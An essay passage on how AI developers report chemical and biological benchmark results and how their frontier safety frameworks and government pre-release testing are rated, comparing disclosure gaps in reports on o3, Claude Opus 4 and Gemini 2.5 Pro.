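In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison. They used STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria range from the number of questions in a test to the conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

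Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, at least in part, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. These reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

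The omissions could lead a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures to conclude that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI's report gave both models 59 per cent on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35.

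Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of one test, which makes the model look better by comparison. The same results can be described as "somewhat better than the last Gemini" or "as good as an expert or better", and most readers would worry only if they read the second description.

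A company that combined the best practices from all three reports would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part. No company met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of its elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. A reader needs the last two to properly answer the fifth and seventh questions on the checklist.

The counts need careful reading because a company gets as much credit for stating how many questions a test has, which takes a few words, as for explaining what would prove its conclusion wrong. They also leave out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, so Anthropic got no credit for its trial of planning with Opus 4. A company could report its tests badly and still make the right decision, but outsiders would have no good way to tell.

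The timing of a safety report also matters. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one, which critics called a breach of its promises to the US government and at an international summit. The report that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June, three months too late to help anyone object before the release, however thorough it was.

### Ratings of the frameworks

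A reader also has to know what the developer promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject alone doesn't explain most of the low scores.

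Stelling and colleagues include threat models under risk identification, where the median score was 16 per cent and even the best practices combined reached only 47 per cent. Independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Readers of a system card that includes a threat model may therefore want to find out who outside the company reviewed it, because the framework may not have required anyone to.

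Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and many wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause has hardly violated its framework by deciding against one.

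These scores measure written promises, which may be looser or stricter than a company's actual practice. The frameworks have also changed since the assessment came out in December 2025. Anthropic has issued several new versions of its policy, so its score of 34 per cent may no longer be accurate. Stelling and colleagues themselves think low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### What has to stay secret

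Developers have good reasons to leave some things out. Publishing the weapons questions that a model answers best would show attackers where the model is most useful. Published questions can also end up in the next model's training data.

Public safety doesn't explain everything that companies withhold. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic says it removed information that could help attackers, but also proprietary information and preliminary analyses that might change. thezvi also found Google's account of Argon's safeguards vague and attributed this to trade secrets.

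A reader can judge each missing detail by what an attacker could do with it. Knowing that 12 experts set a pass mark, that the model had five attempts per question, or that refusals counted as wrong answers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it makes a large difference to someone checking the result. The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions themselves. Even there, Reed and colleagues suggest that a single example, with parts blacked out if necessary, would show readers what kind of skill a private test measures. They cite a set of 33 bioweapons questions that Anthropic used for Opus 4. From the published description, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan.

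When a company has to withhold details, an outsider with access can check them instead. Reed and colleagues gave companies credit for details left out for security reasons if a third party had vouched for them. That seems fair, as long as the third party says what it examined. A statement that an outside group "reviewed" the tests could mean that the group reran them or that it read a summary.

### Government testing and a common scale

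Governments are the obvious candidates to check a developer's decision, because they can see secret material and don't sell the models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished its framework for testing the models by the start of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential, with no indication of when it might be published.

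The scheme is voluntary, and neither side has to publish the results or say that a test took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Help Net Security reports that Google said it was taking part with Argon. Outsiders can conclude very little from either statement because they don't know the standard. They can't tell whether a model met it, or whether a company could release a model that did badly.

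The UK's AISI has shown that a government body can reveal much more without giving attackers instructions. For its Zero Energy range, it published the number of attempts, the protections it had switched off and the mistake that gave the models a head start. Critics used those details to debate what the result meant. The White House could publish its definitions and pass marks while keeping the test questions secret.

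A government could publish a common hazard scale for every developer to use. Biology laboratories in the United States work from shared guidance with four biosafety levels, so two laboratories that handle the same virus start from the same description of the danger. AI companies have no such shared starting point. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This could allow standards to fall across the industry, which a fixed public scale would make harder.

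A capability scale would be difficult to design, because to give a single number, its designers would have to rank a little help for many novices against a lot of help for a few experts. Separate grades for different types of attacker would avoid this problem but make the scale more complicated. The scale would also need written definitions, with tests that the government could update as models improved.
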